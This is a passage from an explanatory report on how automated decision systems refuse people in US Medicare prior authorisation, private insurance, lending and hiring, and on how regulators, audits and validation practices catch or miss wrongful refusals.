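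CMS also has evidence that prior authorisation can save money. After it began requiring prior authorisation for five kinds of outpatient procedure, such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million to $35 million between 2019 and 2023. An evaluation of a similar rule for routine ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. These results support prior authorisation in general, but they don't show that it works as well when reviewers profit from refusals.

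CMS considered severity when it chose the services. It tried to exclude emergencies, care that is risky to delay, and treatments that doctors normally try first. It also wanted services that were expensive or common enough to produce worthwhile savings, and some that were easy to automate. A steroid injection fits these criteria because delaying it is unlikely to kill anyone, though the patient may spend weeks in severe pain.

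The pilot also gives the AI less autonomy where an error would hurt the patient more directly. The AI may approve a request alone, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Doctors can also treat the patient without requesting approval, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

The payment terms discourage this caution. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, Medicare pays its ordinary contractors the cost of their reviews but pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they prevent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, puts that share at up to 20%. A company could therefore earn up to $400 for refusing a $2,000 treatment and nothing for approving it.

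CMS built in several safeguards. The company earns nothing from a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request and wins approval, and it must return its fee after a successful appeal. CMS deducts an allowance for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. It also audits decisions and reduces the fees of companies with poor quality scores. But low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to about 1,000 pages of records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). A company could make up for a 10% cut by issuing about 11% more refusals that aren't overturned.

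The company is also less likely to lose its fee than the rule on appeals suggests. A formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim. Before that, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A patient who goes ahead with the treatment after a refusal may have to pay the bill. If the patient gives up on the treatment, there can be no appeal, and the company keeps its fee.

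### The pilot's first year

CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it, although doctors and one of the companies had warned that this was too soon. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that it had not fully tested its software and would approve every request automatically until it was ready. The automatic approvals protected patients in Ohio from wrongful refusals, but CMS was still starting a national experiment with an unfinished product. Hospitals also seem to test administrative software less than clinical software.

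Outsiders know little about how any of the six companies tested its AI. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) quotes a health economist at Brown University who called the systems "a complete black box". EFF asked for records of tests for accuracy, bias and invented information, and says it is still unclear what data the systems were trained on.

The monitoring was more active. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026.

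| Company and state | What CMS complained about |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases without a decision letter, some after 23 days |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusals |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after a one-month extension |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults that it said had not affected clinical reviews. The letters show that CMS noticed failures within weeks but, as Hanson points out, not whether anyone lost necessary care.

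The records show long delays. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one answer took 83 days. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. One patient in that state, a retired mailman with severe back pain, cancelled an anniversary cruise while he waited. The Office of Senator Cantwell reports that WISeR refused his injection, then approved it more than seven weeks after the first request. He can now walk again, so the delay clearly harmed him.

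Doctors in Ohio told CMS that patients were crying in pain while they waited. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma farmer who had to make an extra five-hour round trip for an injection he had received quarterly for years. These accounts show how delays can affect patients, but not how many patients had similar experiences.

The figures on refusals are harder to interpret. CMS chose these services because it thought doctors overused them, so even a careful reviewer would refuse more requests than usual. EFF found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, a *Washington Post* analysis reported by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) found that 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. The approval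 rate in Medicare Advantage is 92%.

The Texas figures suggest that human review made a large difference. If the figures cover the same requests, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 that were not approved at first. That is reassuring about the reviewers but not about the software, unless it was only meant to approve the obvious cases and pass on the rest.

EFF's account of the records doesn't include figures on how many people appealed or how often they won, and nobody has published an independent check of a random sample of refusals. Without such a check, nobody can tell how much of the saving comes from refusing needless procedures and how much from refusing treatments that patients needed.

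The pilot may expand to more serious care before that evidence exists. In a June 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans in later years. Congress could stop the pilot first. In July 2026, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House of Representatives committee had already approved a bill that included a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

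### Automated refusals in private plans

Private insurers have used such tools for longer, and a Senate investigation made some of their internal records public. In October 2024, the majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together insured nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The investigation focused on post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients need after leaving hospital.

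UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Humana refused it at more than 16 times its overall refusal rate. CVS expected to save more than $77 million over three years from a project that used AI to reduce spending on nursing facilities. If insurers were most reluctant to refuse care where a mistake could do the most harm, we would expect the opposite. A frail patient who goes home too early may fall or return to hospital, but nursing care is expensive, so refusing it saves the insurer more.

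The figures come from the companies' own records, but they don't prove that AI caused the increase. Insurers had relaxed prior authorisation during the pandemic, which probably made the 2020 rate unusually low. The evidence from UnitedHealthcare's test of a tool for automating reviews is also ambiguous. The tool worked faster and led to more refusals, which staff attributed to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. A committee provisionally approved it. Staff may have been right, but a company that saves money from refusals has little reason to question that explanation.

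In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died made a stronger accusation against UnitedHealth, UnitedHealthcare's parent company. They sued in Minnesota, alleging that it used estimates from a tool called nH Predict to override doctors and stop paying for care too early. The tool compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long they will need post-acute care. The families also alleged that it had an error rate of 90%, because the company reversed about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff and families plan care.

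Managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's estimate, and later within 1%, according to internal documents reported by STAT. An employee with such a target may have little freedom to disagree with the software, even if the employee formally makes the decision.

In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of good faith. UnitedHealth's documents had told members that clinical staff or doctors would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict had caused wrongful refusals. The two sides then argued over how many internal documents UnitedHealth had to hand over.

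Cigna's PxDx system shows how little human review can involve. It compares each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts a given test or procedure, and sends claims that don't match to a doctor, who refuses them in batches. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

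PxDx seems to be a simple matching rule rather than AI in the modern sense. Cigna says it mainly applies to cheap tests, speeds up payment, and never blocks treatment because it runs only after the patient has had the test. A wrong refusal therefore usually leads to an unexpected bill, which is less serious than missed care. Light checking could be reasonable for such errors, but Cigna also had reason to expect that few patients would challenge them. When it considered adding one test to the system, it estimated that 5% of patients would appeal.

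### What a successful appeal proves

The 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit is not the error rate for all refusals, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have strong evidence. The refusals they challenge are probably wrong more often than the rest.

In 2023, about 117 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals led to an appeal. Insurers reversed 96 of those refusals and upheld 21. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld refusal was right, the error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.9%, because the 883 refusals that nobody appealed might all have been right or all wrong.

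An audit of a random sample of refusals avoids this problem. In 2022, the health department's inspector general reviewed refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019 and reported that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure is from an earlier year and can't be compared exactly with the 2023 appeals, but it is near the bottom of the possible range and far below the 81.7% of appeals that succeeded.

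The lawsuit provides even less information about unchallenged refusals. It alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, or about two in every 1,000 refusals. Even if insurers reversed both, that wouldn't show whether the other 998 were correct.

A refusal reversed on appeal may have been reasonable when it was made, because the doctor may have sent better records with the appeal. Even a wrong refusal doesn't show that the software was wrong, since a person may have misread or ignored its output. An error rate for the tool would also have to include its approvals. If 6.4% of requests are refused and 13% of refusals are wrong, then about 0.8% of all requests are wrongly refused, which would be around 400,000 of the nearly 50 million requests in 2023.

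High reversal rates are still a reason to investigate. In a June 2026 report that Yaver links to, the inspector general found that Medicare Advantage insurers had reversed nearly all the refusals of nursing-facility care that patients appealed. An insurer that reverses almost every refusal that patients appeal should also check a sample of the refusals they don't.

### Laws that require a clinician

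Several states now require a person to make or review refusals to pay for care. California's law, which took effect in January 2025, requires a doctor or other qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and requires any AI tool to consider the patient's own medical history. Texas has barred insurers from leaving refusals entirely to automated systems, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal.

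It is too early to tell whether these laws have reduced wrongful refusals. A useful study would compare random samples of refusals from before and after a law took effect, and preferably include samples from states without such a law. Data required by new federal rules may help a little with this comparison. InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims* reports that insurers subject to the rules have had to publish their approval and refusal rates since March 2026. But the first figures cover 2025, when California's law was already in force, so they give no baseline from before it, and a refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

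Cigna's doctors were signing refusals before these laws existed, so requiring only a signature may change very little. A law is more likely to make a difference if it requires the clinician to read the patient's records, and if regulators check how long reviews take and how often clinicians disagree with the software.

State laws also don't apply to many of the patients discussed in this section, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans and health plans that large employers fund themselves. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and have a qualified professional review refusals made on medical grounds. WISeR has a similar requirement, but it pays the company that employs the reviewer more when the refusal stands.

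## How do lenders check their models, and which errors do they miss?

A lender that wrongly refuses a loan loses the interest it would have earned, so it has some financial reason to avoid the mistake, whereas a health insurer that wrongly refuses a request keeps the money. For decades, lenders have used statistical models to predict repayment, and bank supervisors have long published detailed advice on checking them. The checks work much better for loans that go unpaid than for loans wrongly refused, because a lender seldom finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

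### The error that leaves no record

A lending model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or fail to repay. A false negative is a default that the model did not predict. The lender loses part of the loan, and the loss appears in its accounts. The borrower may also face debt collectors or lose a home. A false positive is an applicant who would have repaid but whom the model marked as too risky. That person may have to borrow at a higher rate, or give up a house or a university place. The lender loses only some profit, and because it made no loan, it has no repayment record to show that the refusal was a mistake.

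Some of these refusals are reasonable. If a lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default, it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. It will sensibly refuse people with a 20% risk, although four in five of them would have repaid. A refusal is an avoidable mistake when a better model would have put the person's risk below 10%.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the model is wrong about only one group.

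| Applicants | Number | Predicted default rate | True default rate | What the lender sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 4% | 4% | 28 defaults |
| Refused, long credit history | 200 | 20% | 20% | Nothing |
| Refused, short credit history | 100 | 15% | 6% | Nothing |

Lending to the 100 people with short histories would have earned $94,000 from those who repaid and lost $54,000 on the rest, a profit of $40,000. The lender's records don't show this missed profit, and they make the model look perfect because it predicted 28 defaults and 28 people defaulted.

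The lender now tests two possible replacements on its past loans. The first is stricter and would have refused 50 of the 700 borrowers, including 10 who defaulted. It would have avoided $90,000 in losses and given up $40,000 in profit, so the test shows a gain of $50,000. The second would have approved the 100 people with short histories. It would have earned the lender $40,000 more, but the test shows no gain because the lender has no repayment records for them. Tests on past loans can therefore show gains from refusing more people, but not from refusing fewer. If the lender also trains its next model on those loans, that model will again learn little about people with short histories.

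Lenders use several methods, known as "reject inference", to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The cheapest is to assume that they would have behaved like approved borrowers with similar records, but this assumption may be the mistake the lender needs to find. Lenders can also buy data on how refused applicants repaid other companies' loans, though these data leave out everyone who could not borrow elsewhere.

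The most reliable way for a lender to check its model is to lend to some people it would refuse if it followed the model. A lender that trusts its model expects to lose $500 on each test loan to someone with a short credit history, so it expects 100 such loans to lose $50,000, even though they would actually earn $40,000. A small trial may also be inconclusive. If the model is right, the lender should expect three defaults among 20 loans, but there is still about an 18% chance of no more than one.

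A high-cost lender in Britain assigned applications more or less at random to its loan examiners, some of whom were more lenient than others. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) used this to measure, without a special trial, how borrowers repaid when a stricter examiner would have refused them. Judged by long-run profits, the lender was refusing too many immigrants and older people, but the short-run measure it used to assess its examiners did not show this bias. The paper calculated that replacing the examiners' decisions with a rule based on machine learning would have raised profits and removed the bias. A lender that keeps its old methods out of caution may therefore continue to refuse people wrongly.

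### What supervisors ask of banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which both supervise US banks, issued guidance on the risks of models, known as SR 11-7. They replaced it in April 2026, together with a third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the central idea of "effective challenge". Experts who are independent enough to be objective, and influential enough to get a model changed, should examine it critically. They have three main tasks:

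1. Judge the design, including the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests.
2. Compare the model's predictions with what actually happened.
3. Monitor the model in use, and adjust or rebuild it if it stops performing as expected.

Under supervisors' guidance, banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a business need is urgent, a bank may start using the model sooner but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to vendor products, even when the vendor will not share its code or data. Supervisors therefore expect banks to do the local evaluation that many hospitals skip.

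The effort should also rise with a model's "materiality", which depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on it, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio. For a model that the bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to list it and keep an eye on it. This is proportionate deployment, but with severity measured from the bank's side. A model behind $10 billion of mortgages will usually get more scrutiny than one behind $10 million of emergency loans, even if a wrongful refusal does more harm to someone who needs the emergency loan. (EU law, by contrast, classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk whatever the size of the portfolio.)

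The 2011 guidance defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused models. The new version narrows this to "adverse financial consequences". Under the new wording, a wrongful refusal matters only if it costs somebody money, and the guidance is mostly about the bank's money. The change may make little difference in practice, since bank supervisors have always cared most about banks' losses. The second task in the list can't reveal wrongful refusals under either definition, because it relies on what "actually happened", and a loan that was never made has no outcome to check.

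The new guidance is also easier to ignore. The Federal Reserve says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. The Fed expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so banks must choose their own controls for these systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask banks how they use such AI, and withdrew the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

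Lighter rules can reasonably be defended, because a small bank with a few simple models does not need a global bank's validation department, and pointless checks use up money that could pay for useful ones. But the largest banks already had the strongest reasons to check their models, and the guidance was never aimed at the non-bank companies that make many online loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), estimates that US rules on discrimination in lending cover about 12,000 banks and similar institutions and 482,000 other lenders, though it does not say how much each group lends.

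### Telling applicants why

US law gives refused applicants a limited way to check the decision themselves. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not accept "your score was too low" as a reason and makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. The CFPB's summary of its 2026 changes to the regulation, in *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to this duty.

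With a simple scoring model, the lender can find the reasons for a refusal by looking at the points. If an applicant lost 40 points for a short credit history, 25 for large card balances and 5 for a recent move, the first two are the main reasons. A complex model may count a large balance against one applicant and not another, depending on the rest of their records. The lender then needs a second method to estimate how much each factor contributed, and different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. This helps explain why FICO kept its models simple.

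Reasons for a refusal are most useful when the lender has a fact wrong. An applicant who learns that a missed payment led to the refusal can object that the debt belongs to someone else. Reasons are less useful when the model draws the wrong conclusion from correct facts. The 100 people in the example would learn that their credit histories were short, which they probably knew, but not that people like them usually repay.

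### What British firms report

Britain has better figures on how financial firms use AI. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed firms four times, most recently for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026). The surveys cover the whole industry, including insurers and investment firms, so they give only indirect evidence about lending.

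In the 2024 edition, firms rated 62% of their AI uses low in materiality and 16% high, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). Some 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures suggest caution, especially as most uses were minor, but they don't show whether firms gave AI less autonomy in the important uses than in the minor ones. A lender may also describe its system as less than fully autonomous because staff decide borderline cases, even if software alone refuses the lowest-scoring applicants.

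By 2026, 86% of firms used AI, up from 75% two years earlier, but few let it trade by itself (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). A Chinese summary of the *Financial Times*' coverage, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. (The 2% figure for 2024 is a share of uses, not firms.) Fewer than a tenth expected agents to carry out trades within a year, and JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI make trading decisions by itself. A bad trade can cost a firm millions within minutes, and the firm bears the whole loss, so we would expect even a firm that gave no thought to its customers to be cautious about trading.

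Firms seem less careful about finding out how their systems work. In a 2024 survey, nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. In 2026, only 24% said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provide more than half of the systems firms consider most important. In the 2024 survey, they provided a third of all AI uses. The two figures don't show a trend, because one covers only important systems, but they don't suggest that firms keep their most important AI in-house, where they could inspect it fully.

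Only about 100 firms completed the 2026 survey, and they described their own practices. The regulator may have a less favourable view. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has found failings in how more than 200 financial companies use AI and that lawyers expect it to take action.

### Does machine learning refuse fewer good borrowers?

A more accurate model could reduce both errors at once. It might identify reliable borrowers with short credit histories, known as "thin files", whom lenders using older scores reject for lack of information.

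New kinds of data seem to help lenders predict who will fail to pay. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 250,000 purchases at a German online shop that let customers pay later, and predicted who would fail to pay from traces such as device type, email provider and time of day. Measured by AUC, as in the sepsis studies, these traces scored 0.70, the credit bureau's score 0.68, and the two combined 0.74. The traces worked about as well for customers who had no credit score. But the type of phone a person owns partly reflects their income, and may also be related to age or ethnicity, so a lender that uses such data has more need to check whom it refuses.

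The lending platform Upstart told the CFPB in 2019 that its model had similar benefits. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and charged 16% less interest on average, and approvals rose for every racial and ethnic group Upstart tested. The CFPB published these results, but Upstart produced them. They measure approvals and prices, not whether the applicants the model still rejected would have repaid.

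Better prediction does not help everyone equally. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared standard regression with random forests on millions of US mortgages. The random forests predicted defaults somewhat better. In a simulated market, they slightly increased the number of people who could get a loan and slightly narrowed the gaps in approval between racial groups. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to receive a more favourable risk estimate, and differences in interest rates grew, both between groups and within them. Lenders had approved all of these mortgages, so the study had to estimate how excluded applicants might fare.

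A complex model cannot make up for missing information. *How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that US credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less data. It estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in approvals. Imprecise scores for a small group of applicants barely affect a lender's total profits, but they can lead to repeated refusals for people in that group, because lenders using the same files tend to make the same mistake.

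A gap in refusal rates does not prove that refusals were wrongful, however. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found that differences in credit scores, debts and other measures of risk explain most of the racial gap in US mortgage refusals, leaving one or two percentage points unexplained. They conclude that lenders now treat similar applicants of different races more equally than earlier research had suggested. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's results, because a lender can treat two people with the same score identically even though the score is less accurate for one of them.

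### The Earnest settlement

A lender can miss a problem by not testing for it. In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle Massachusetts's allegations about its lending, including its use of AI. The Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason.

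One of Earnest's models used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college or university. This figure may help to predict defaults, but it penalises a reliable applicant for defaults by others who went there. According to the state, using it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or to get worse terms. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary decisions by its staff. If so, the software could have copied their mistakes.

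The ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes a three-stage process at Earnest in which "knockout rules" rejected some applicants early. One rule automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration status. Such a rule is much cruder than a predictive model, and because the lender makes no loans to the group, it cannot learn how that group repays. The state alleged that some of the notices Earnest sent to rejected applicants were inaccurate. If so, those applicants could not have relied on the stated reasons to find the error.

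Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, to adopt written policies on AI, and to report regularly to the state. The allegations never went to trial, and one company's practices don't show what is typical. But the harm the state described fell on applicants, and it came to light through a regulator's investigation rather than through losses in Earnest's accounts.

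### Fewer legal reasons to look

Until 2026, federal rules gave every US lender a reason to look for such problems. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", under which a policy could be illegal because of its disparate impact, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. A lender could defend the policy by showing a business need for it, but might still lose if another policy would have met the same need with less disparate impact.

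Ordinary validation overlooks refused applicants, so careful lenders also searched for alternative models. They could train several models and compare how accurate each was and how many applicants it refused from each group. If dropping one variable barely changed the accuracy but led to many more approvals for Black applicants, that variable had probably caused refusals that the lender had no good reason to make. The search could not show whether a particular applicant would have repaid.

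In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use disparate-impact liability as little as possible. The OCC removed it from its bank examinations that July. The CFPB then deleted the effects test from Regulation B, a change that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans only intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a stand-in for race. It also worries that the effects test led some lenders to consider race when setting policies and deterred others from trying new methods. The deterrent matters because borrowers with little credit history may need lenders to use new data.

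The CFPB acknowledges that lenders may now spend less on testing and auditing their models for disparate impact and on evaluating alternatives. It also accepts that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more, but says it lacks the data to estimate how many. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule severely weakens the agency's enforcement of fair lending.

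One industry group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to anyone who is creditworthy. The earlier example partly supports this, since the lender was missing $40,000 in profit. But the lender could not see the missed profit in its records, and the $40,000 excluded what the refused applicants lost. Suppose finding the mistake would cost $60,000. The missed profit alone would not justify the search. A 2% chance of a $2.5 million settlement like Earnest's would add $50,000, raising the expected benefit to $90,000 and making the search worthwhile. If a change in the law cut that chance to 0.5%, the expected benefit would fall to $52,500, which is less than the search would cost.

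How far the risk has fallen depends on the loan and the state. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and some states have similar laws for other credit. Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest under both state and federal law, and it can still enforce the state law. Borrowers with student loans, car loans and credit cards in states without such laws have lost the most protection. Some lenders will probably continue testing, since several industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race statistically to check the effects of their policies.

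The rule also restricts one of the few sources of evidence about refused applicants. Through "special purpose credit programs", lenders can offer loans to disadvantaged groups, often to people they would normally refuse, and so learn whether those people repay. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes. The CFPB believes that few such programmes exist and says lenders can redesign them around other criteria, such as economic disadvantage.

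Two companies that test lending models, BLDS and SolasAI, have joined fair-housing groups in suing the CFPB over the rule. Both companies have a financial interest, because the rule affects the firms that lenders hire to look for violations. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 2027.

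## Do employers check hiring software before it rejects people?

Lenders in the United States must tell applicants why they were refused, but employers rarely have to explain a rejection. Employers also lose little by rejecting a good candidate. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 20 of them would do it well. If screening software discards 15 of those 20, the employer still has five good candidates and will probably fill the post without noticing a problem. The other 15 can't get that chance back once someone else has the job. If several employers reject them for the same reason, they may be out of work for months.

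### Where software acts in hiring

AI can affect an application at four stages:

1. Advertising. Job sites and social networks choose who sees a vacancy. Someone who never sees it has no rejection to challenge.
2. Screening. Software filters or ranks CVs, increasingly with large language models, the technology behind chatbots.
3. Assessment. Applicants answer questions or play games, and software scores them for skills or personality traits.
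4. Interviews. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, report that algorithms which score recorded answers are now in wide use. Some newer systems also conduct the interview.

Estimates of how many employers use such software vary widely. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a Society for Human Resource Management finding that about one in four organisations use automation or AI in hiring. The University of Washington (2024) estimates the share at 99% among the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, but this counts any form of automation. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI to filter and rank candidates.

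None of these figures measures how often software rejects people without human review. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many small companies and public agencies use general-purpose language models without adapting them to hiring, but business secrecy makes this hard to confirm. Anecdotally, some recruiters also use chatbots without their employer's approval, so the employer can't have tested them.

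A ranking can have the same effect as a rejection even if a person makes every formal decision. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50 CVs, no one reads the other 950. The recruiter also may not correct the software's mistakes among those 50. In an experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people who chose between candidates mirrored the biases of the AI that advised them.

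### Why wrongful rejections stay hidden

Employers, like lenders, don't find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Lenders at least know whether their borrowers repaid, but employers may have only managers' opinions of the people they hired. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out that such opinions can be biased against minorities, and that software trained on current employees tends to favour applicants who resemble them.

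When many employers buy the same product, it can wrongly reject the same applicant at many of them. Suppose each of ten employers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular good candidate. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten rely on one model that judges her the same way each time, the chance is 30%. In practice, employers have different requirements and settings, so the true figure would be between the two. Each employer sees only its own rejections, so the vendor is much better placed to notice the pattern.

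Even a large audit may not show whether rejections were wrong. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service between 2017 and 2022. Overall, the groups fared about equally, but there were disparities by age, by salary and for people who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group. The auditors had no data on applicants' qualifications or on what employers did later, so they couldn't tell whether the software, the staff or something else had caused the disparities.

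### What vendors claim

In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or unequal effects on different groups. The vendors generally didn't make clear whether they had checked that their scores predicted anything useful. One company, Good&Co, had published fairly rigorous studies of its personality test, but nothing similar for the algorithm that used the results to judge "culture fit". The researchers read only public material, so some vendors may have shown customers more.

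Vendors that made specific promises about fairness concentrated on the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US discrimination law. If 50% of men pass a test, for example, at least 40% of women should pass. Some vendors tested their models against this rule and removed information that caused a gap. This is a real safeguard, but choosing candidates at random would also meet the rule, so an employer needs separate evidence that the product can identify suitable candidates.

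The vendor Eightfold has since published results for both. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Eightfold employees, compared the company's Match Score model with general-purpose language models on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. Match Score had an AUC of 0.85, while the best language models scored 0.77. With Match Score, the pass rate of the lowest-scoring racial group was 96% of the highest group's, compared with 81% for the best language model. Match Score did slightly worse than GPT-4o on equality between men and women.

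Eightfold counted a candidate as successful if they reached a stage such as an interview, an offer or a job, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with employers' decisions and doesn't show that Match Score finds better workers. If recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when they made those decisions, the figure also partly measures the software's influence on them. Eightfold also chose the data, the rival models and the instructions given to those models.

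Outside checks have been less favourable. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of recruitment vendors by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, which made almost 300 recommendations. The regulator found, among other problems, tools that could filter candidates by protected characteristics or that guessed their gender or ethnicity. Another outside test, with 94 participants, found that two commercial products that infer personality could give unstable scores when researchers changed details such as the file format.

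One of the most careful designs that Zhao and Wei describe checks apprenticeship adverts before publication, rather than judging applicants. Britain's Department for Education has published error rates for the system's 11 checks. Staff review more of the riskier cases, and an advert goes to a person if the software fails. The system was not yet in use when the department described it, but the design shows that an organisation can match human review to risk and publish the details. A wrongly blocked advert is much easier to put right than a wrongful rejection.

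### Do language models favour some names?

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them identical applications under different names. In one US experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The same method works on language models, where it is much cheaper.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports an early test in which three models ranked more than 550 real CVs with different names attached. The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. These figures measure how often the models favoured a group, but not by how much.

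Later models seem to behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured those candidates, and most slightly favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. With 1,000 candidates in each group, a 3-point gap means 30 more phone screens for one group. The pattern for gender was similar, with most of the newer models favouring women.

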